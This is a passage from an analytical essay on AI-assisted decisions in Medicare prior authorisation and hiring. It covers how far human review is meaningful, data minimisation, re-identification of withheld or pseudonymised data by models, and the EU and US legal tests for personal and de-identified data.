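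In a March 2026 letter, CMS told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS had already told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days when the limit was three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems but called them a natural part of a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

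Delay can still harm patients who eventually get approval. The office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published data from 16 hospitals there showing that patients were waiting two to four times as long to complete the affected procedures. Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. These reports come from people close to the problem, though hospitals also lose income when Medicare refuses treatment.

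The best evidence on outcomes so far is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports changes in how often patients received each kind of treatment.

| Treatment | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
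| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the bottom row is small and statistically insignificant, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the larger falls above it. The effect weakened in the second quarter, and Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. Some doctors may also have stopped asking for approval. The figures measure the whole programme, including its delays and paperwork, so they don't show how much the software and the clinicians each contributed.

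The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal of the pilot, but opponents in Congress will have another chance to stop it when the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### British employers who called it decision support

The clearest record in hiring comes from a 2026 report by the ICO, a regulator that asked more than 30 employers how they used their tools and then looked at the evidence. Most believed that their software only supported decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, the part of the report on human review, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

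Hiring tools typically analyse written applications and skills tests, then give each applicant a score for "fit". The employer sets how much weight qualities such as adaptability carry. A hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and can usually open the applicant's answers, and in some firms the CV as well. In principle, the manager can see at least as much information as the model uses and makes the final decision on every applicant.

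In the ICO's case study, the software labels job applicants green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review them all but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A successful applicant and a rejected one for the same job can therefore receive legally different kinds of decision.

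Review would be most useful for catching wrongful refusals if managers read the low-scoring applications. A manager who reads only the green ones can discover that a high scorer is unsuitable, but not that a low scorer is excellent. The employer won't find out later either, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job (the selective labels problem).

The ICO does not report override rates or how common each practice is across British employers, and it did not test whether managers made better choices than the software. Its finding about labels still matters for interpreting surveys. In 2024, according to figures the ICO cites elsewhere, 55% of AI uses in British financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. If financial firms overstate human involvement as these employers did, the true share without meaningful review could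 be much higher than 2%.

Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals, and 37% acknowledged that they automated rejections entirely. The ICO now expects employers either to give every applicant meaningful human review or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards.

### Nobody counted who saw what

None of this work measured privacy exposure. The researchers who studied Allegheny County and the bail court had detailed records of decisions, but did not report how many people opened each file or what a reader could infer from a score. The disputes over Cigna, UnitedHealth and WISeR are about refusals and delays, and the ICO's findings on human review are about whether a person actually makes the decision.

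The Allegheny tool condensed hundreds of fields into one number, so a worker who trusted it could have opened fewer records about a family, exposing less of the family's information. But workers probably relied on the agency records to see that some scores were too low, so if fewer people had read them, fewer of those errors would have been corrected.

In the bail court, every judge received the same report, including any notes on homelessness or mental illness. Defendants gave up the same amount of privacy whether their judge was among the 10% who beat the algorithm or the 90% who did worse. An organisation that justifies giving reviewers wider access to data because it makes their decisions more accurate would need to know how many of its reviewers become more accurate as a result.

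WISeR sends requests for treatment to private companies that did not previously decide on them, so more parties probably see a patient's medical details. In British hiring, by contrast, a manager who never opens the low scorers' answers learns less about those applicants. If an employer complies with the ICO by having someone read every application, rejected applicants will get a fairer hearing, but more people will see their answers.

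## Tests of whether withheld information can be recovered

A log can record who opened Ruth Amsel's file, but not what they deduced from the parts they saw. Her insurer withholds the psychiatrist's letter from the vendor that runs the model, but this hides her depression from the vendor only if the vendor can't deduce it from the fields it receives. Researchers have studied how few fields a model needs and how much withheld information someone can recover from the remaining fields.

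### How few fields a model needs

In *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), Tran and Fioretto reported that people could sometimes disclose as little as 10% of their information to a model without reducing its accuracy. Their method starts with a trained model and divides its features into public ones, which the organisation already has, and sensitive ones, which the person might withhold.

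They illustrate it with a loan model that has three features, each scaled from −1 to 1:

*score = 1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income*

The model approves the loan if the score is zero or more. Only the job is public. For an applicant whose job counts as 1.0, the lowest possible score is 0, so the lender can approve the loan without asking for anything else. If the job counts as −0.9, the score could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. If this applicant then discloses a location of 1.0, the highest possible score is −0.9, so the model will refuse the loan whatever the income is. With a location of −1.0, the score could still reach 0.1, so the lender would need the income too.

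Tran and Fioretto call the disclosed features a "core feature set" if they settle the model's answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure the organisation will tolerate. Their algorithm looks for a small set of this kind for each person:

1. Check whether the features disclosed so far settle the answer. If they do, stop.
2. If not, use the disclosed features to estimate the likely values of the undisclosed ones.
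3. Find the undisclosed feature that would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the model's answer.
4. Ask the person for that feature and return to the first step.

Tran and Fioretto tested the algorithm on six public datasets, including ones on credit card default and car insurance claims. In the main tests, they labelled between two and five features as sensitive, treated the rest as public, and averaged the results over 100 random choices. With simple linear models, the algorithm was at least as accurate as using every feature. With small neural networks and no failures allowed, people disclosed less than half of their sensitive features, and up to 90% fewer on some datasets, at similar accuracy. When the allowed failure probability was raised to as much as 10%, disclosure fell to about 5%.

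The 10% figure is a share of the sensitive features only. The bank dataset has 16 features, so if five are sensitive, the model already has the other 11. Someone who discloses 10% of the sensitive features supplies half a feature on average, so the model uses about 72% of the full set. The result shows that many sensitive fields are redundant once a model has the other fields, but not that a model can run on a tenth of a claim file.

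A field can be redundant because it hardly affects the answer or because the other fields reveal it. Withholding the field helps privacy only in the first case. Tran and Fioretto measure "data leakage" as the percentage of sensitive features that people have to provide, so a hidden income counts as fully protected even if anyone could guess it from the applicant's job and address. The second step of their algorithm makes such guesses.

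The method offers one protection beyond the count. When δ is zero and the model is linear, the disclosed features determine the answer, so the recommendation can't reveal anything more about the hidden ones. However, the algorithm preserves the model's answer whether or not it is right. In Amsel's case, it might have refused the claim on three fields instead of seven, with the lorries still missing.

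People with borderline cases also have to disclose more than people whose cases are clear. Tran and Fioretto leave unequal effects on different groups to later research. An insurer would also have to build its claims process around the method, because asking for one field at a time protects little if the insurer collected the whole file at intake. An insurer that already has the whole file could still use the method to decide which fields to send to the vendor.

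Two years later, both researchers helped to test how minimisation affects privacy. Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, removed as much training data as they could while keeping models accurate, then measured how well an attacker could reconstruct values or re-identify people. The privacy that minimisation delivered did not match what people expect from it. The experiments concern the data that developers train a model on, rather than one claimant's live file, but in both cases withheld values can be inferred from related fields.

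### Fields that stand in for the missing ones

Amsel's insurer might withhold the psychiatrist's letter but send the vendor a medication list. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants have a record of depression, and 70 of those 100 take an antidepressant. Another 45 of the remaining 900 also take one, because doctors prescribe some antidepressants for nerve pain too. The vendor can then estimate a 61% probability (70 out of 115) that a claimant with an antidepressant on the list has a record of depression, compared with 10% for claimants in general.

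A compliance officer could spot that connection and drop the medication list, but people can't see some other connections. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' recorded race from scans that had no label or note attached. The models had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, where guessing would score 0.5. Clinical experts generally can't tell a patient's race from such images.

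The researchers looked for but did not find an ordinary explanation for the models' ability to predict race. Body mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of disease scored 0.61. The models could still predict race from images that the researchers had cropped, blurred or otherwise degraded, so the information is hard to remove without ruining the scan.

CheXpert, the model in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, received only the image. A dataset can hardly have fewer fields, yet a model can be trained to predict the patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues had to train their models specifically to do this, using images labelled with race, so their result doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses race or that its operator knows the patient's race. But a hospital can't truthfully claim that the operator has no way to find out.

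Coded fields can also identify someone whose name is withheld. Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 disability claims a year, with claimants spread evenly across 40 ages, 200 job codes and 250 possible dates of stopping work. Those three fields have two million possible combinations, or 100 for every claim, so Amsel's combination is almost certainly unique. Anyone with her employer's absence records could find her row and read the diagnosis code beside it.

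The insurer could reduce the risk considerably by making the fields coarser, though the model would lose some useful detail. With ten-year age bands, and the year she stopped work instead of the date, there are only 800 combinations, and about 25 claimants share each one. A privacy assessment that only counts fields would miss this improvement, because the number of fields stays the same.

### What language models recover from text

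Free text is harder to make safe than coded fields because nobody can list in advance everything it reveals. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses about 95% of the time. It could still infer traits after software had removed obvious identifiers from the text.

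An answer counted as right if it agreed with that of human readers who had studied the same profiles. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do quickly and cheaply what a patient investigator could already do. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as people and was 240 times as fast.

Newer models can sometimes identify a person, which is harder than inferring a trait. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. In some cases, that was enough to identify the interviewee. Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to trace because they publish it under their names, while most disability claimants have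 no such public record.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous profiles, for example by linking accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn pages. At a setting where 90% of the claimed matches were correct, the models found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

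These people had written a good deal online, and the researchers chose cases where they could check the answer. Amsel's seven coded fields contain far less information. The note about the lorries is closer to the text in these experiments. It mentions a short-staffed night shift, a supervisor who loads boxes herself and roughly when she stopped. A colleague's online complaint about the same warehouse might supply the other details needed to identify her. An insurer that replaces her name with a code but sends such notes to a vendor should not assume that the code protects her.

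None of these experiments used claim files, so it is unknown how often a vendor could identify a claimant from one. The results are better evidence that recovering withheld information now takes less human effort, because in each experiment software did work that had previously needed a person with time and a reason to look.

### When coded data are personal to the recipient

Whether a vendor could identify Amsel affects both her privacy and how the law applies. The EU's Court of Justice considered data sent without the key in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P, decided 4 September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte.

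Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the EDPS agreed. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, sets out three findings.

The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the regulator did not have to analyse the content or effects of each comment. By that reasoning, a case manager's typed explanation for an override is information about both him and Amsel.

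It also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, replacing names with codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal data for that recipient. Chiara (2025), in a note on the case, calls this a "relative approach" to the definition of personal data.

The third finding limits the second, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and courts must assess it from that organisation's point of view. The SRB could identify the people who commented, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

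The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. For Amsel's claim, the case means that the seven fields remain personal data for the insurer, which holds the key and must tell her about the vendor. The vendor may be able to argue that it holds no personal data, but only if it has no realistic way to identify her. An insurer that wants to rely on this argument would need a contract that keeps the key from the vendor, and would need to ensure that support staff never put a claimant's name in an email.

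The EDPB's earlier draft guidance treated coded data as personal if anyone could link them to a person. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft dated 7 July, data may instead be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them. The final guidelines are to replace regulators' 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques.

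### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that, under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. He presents this as putting the EDPS v SRB ruling into legislation. Europe's regulators disagree, and White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

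The ruling gives some support to both. The Court accepted that a recipient's abilities matter, but it judged the duty to inform from the sender's point of view. A definition that starts from each organisation's abilities would need to keep that rule about the duty to inform, or the sender and the recipient might each find a reason to tell Amsel nothing.

Regulators also objected to the drafting. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the law to define what personal data are rather than what they are not, and they opposed letting the Commission decide through later implementing acts which data stop being personal after pseudonymisation. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a narrower definition would formally make large categories of advertising data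 non-personal, and that hostile states and fraudsters could exploit this further down the chain of data brokers.

The member states rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, replaces it with a new Article 29a. The article would move part of the existing test, which is based on the means someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, from the GDPR's recitals into its binding articles. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people. The opinion would not bind organisations directly, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

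Supporters of the Commission's version think this gives businesses too little certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that the reference to an organisation's "actual" capabilities now appears only in a recital. The article supports the wording because regulators have sometimes considered purely hypothetical ways of identifying people.

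The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition and clarifies when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled many changes of their own. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions alone. Until the two sides agree, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

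### Why better re-identification changes the legal answer

Under a test based on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, the result depends on cost, time and available technology. Suppose an investigator needs three hours to identify one claimant from coded fields and notes. At that rate, 20,000 claims would take 60,000 hours, and a vendor could reasonably argue that nobody would do it. If software does the same work for $2 a claimant, the total is $40,000. The vendor's argument is then much weaker, and the same data may have become personal data in its hands.

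The vendor would then have duties it had not planned for. It might need a legal basis for anything it does with the data for its own purposes, such as improving a product sold to other insurers, and it would have to handle the fields as health data. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) advises organisations to reassess anonymised datasets periodically because the risk may increase as AI and re-identification techniques develop. Reassessment works poorly for copies an organisation has already given away. A vendor that deletes each claim's fields soon after scoring them has much less to reassess.

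The experiments with the strongest results used long, distinctive text and a public profile to match it with, so they don't show that every coded dataset is now personal data for everyone. A vendor that holds only an age band, a broad job category and a year has a far better case that identification is impractical than one that holds telephone notes. It should still be able to show what it tested and when, because such a claim goes out of date.

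### The two American routes

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives hospitals and health plans two ways to de-identify records so that its privacy rule no longer covers the data. Under the first, called safe harbor, the organisation removes 18 listed types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, most geographic detail below state level, and every part of a date except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a person.

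The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is very small, given the other information the recipient could reasonably obtain, and must document the methods and results.

HIPAA does not cover Amsel's disability insurer, but a hospital that wanted to share similar fields would have to choose between these routes. Safe harbor would not allow the exact date she stopped work. Her age, 54, could stay, because only ages of 90 and above have to be grouped together. The hospital could keep a code that links back to her if it did not derive the code from her information and did not share the key.

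Better re-identification affects the two routes differently. An expert has to consider whether a recipient could identify people in the data, so cheaper and more capable software should make a finding of "very small" risk harder to reach. HIPAA sets no expiry date for such findings, but according to the US health department's guidance, some experts certify data for a limited time because technology and available information change.

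Safe harbor relies mainly on a fixed list of 18 identifiers. Under the same guidance, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give an organisation "actual knowledge" that its own data are identifiable. A hospital could therefore read about all the experiments described above and still qualify by removing those identifiers from its clinical notes. Race is not on the list, so a scan can qualify even if it contains enough information to predict the patient's race.

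This makes safe harbor easy to apply but a weak guide to the actual risk of re-identification, especially for text. Data that an American hospital has properly de-identified could still be personal data under the GDPR if the recipient has realistic means of identifying the patients.

### Staff who open records without a reason

An employee with a valid login can read a file directly, which takes less effort than inferring what it contains. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state agreed to pay $240,000 to settle a federal investigation. According to the US health department, 23 security guards in the emergency department had used their logins to view the records of 419 people without a job-related reason.

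The Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000 in 2019, after dozens of employees had looked at a well-known patient's record without needing to. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. The regulator faulted the hospital for not checking its access logs regularly enough and for not requiring a second proof of identity at login.

These two cases show that broad permissions expose patients to staff who have no part in their care, but they can't show how common such incidents are. Regulators learn mainly about incidents that someone detects and reports, and a hospital that seldom checks its logs will detect few. Withholding fields from a model would not have protected any of these patients, because nobody used a model to read their records.

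An insurer has the same weakness if every case manager can open every claim. With 200 case managers and 20,000 claims, there are four million possible pairs of manager and claim. If each manager can open only the claims assigned to him, there are 20,000. That removes 99.5% of the possible access, and the person who decides Amsel's claim can still see the whole file. Departments need exceptions for sickness, holidays and second opinions, but they can log each exception and ask for a reason.

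### An AI system that decides what to pass on

An organisation could also put another AI system between the file and its users to decide what each of them should see. In *Examining the Effect of Explanations of AI Privacy Redaction in AI-mediated Interactions*, Kaushik, Sap and Onoue (2026) tested how people respond to such an intermediary. Their 180 participants each played an outside collaborator who wanted to learn about a research study. A language model played the researcher, who had access to names, genders and other private details. The intermediary removed those details from the researcher's messages before the participant saw them.

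The experiment varied how much the system removed and how fully it explained the removals. Participants who received explanations believed the system protected privacy better, though the effect was fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. They relied on the explanations more, and found them more helpful, when the system had removed a lot. Trust varied with participants' age and familiarity with AI.

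Kaushik and colleagues had checked separately that their system removed private details in this setting. The participants couldn't check this because they never saw the original messages. Their greater confidence therefore shows how explanations affect people, and an explanation could just as easily reassure someone about a system that works badly. The task, removing personal identifiers, was also relatively simple. The experiment did not test judgements about relevance, such as whether an old depressive episode matters to a back claim.

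Explaining why information was withheld can reveal that information. The explanation "I removed a psychiatrist's letter because it is unrelated to the back injury" would reveal to Amsel's case manager nearly everything the removal was meant to hide. "I removed one document" would reveal much less, but he could not judge from it whether the removal was right. Kaushik and colleagues recognise this conflict and note that very general explanations can make a system's actions seem arbitrary.

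The intermediary also has to read everything to decide what to remove. In the earlier count of a 12-field file, giving five fields to the model and the other seven to the reviewer produced 12 field views. An intermediary that reads all 12 first brings the total to 24, the same as if the model and the reviewer had both seen the whole file. The intermediary may still be worthwhile if it runs on the insurer's own computers and keeps no copy, because fewer people and outside companies then see the sensitive fields. If another vendor runs it, Amsel has one more company to worry about.

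### Restricting the model or restricting the reviewer

The two kinds of restriction protect Amsel from different parties, and each can fail in its own way.

| | Giving the model less | Giving the reviewer less |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses direct access | The vendor, its staff and anyone who steals its copy | The case manager and anyone who misuses his login |
| Who can still open the whole file | Case managers and other insurance staff | Whoever operates the model or intermediary |
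| How hidden facts can come out | Through related fields, images and notes | Through the recommendation or an explanation of it |
| What can go wrong with the decision | The model misses a relevant fact and the reviewer does not make up for it | The reviewer cannot tell that the model misread a hidden fact |
| Main legal difficulty | The remaining data may still be personal, or too poor for the purpose | The decision may no longer count as human |

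Withholding fields from the model is the safer choice when the vendor is the main concern and those fields have little to do with the outcome. If a field does matter, someone has to supply it, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that a person always will. The insurer should also test the fields the model still receives. For example, it could try to predict the withheld fields from them, then drop or coarsen whichever field makes the prediction easiest.

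Restricting the reviewer's access addresses snooping more directly, but it removes facts he may need to overrule the model. Limiting each reviewer to the claims assigned to him avoids much of that loss, because Amsel's case manager could still open the psychiatrist's letter if the claim depended on it.
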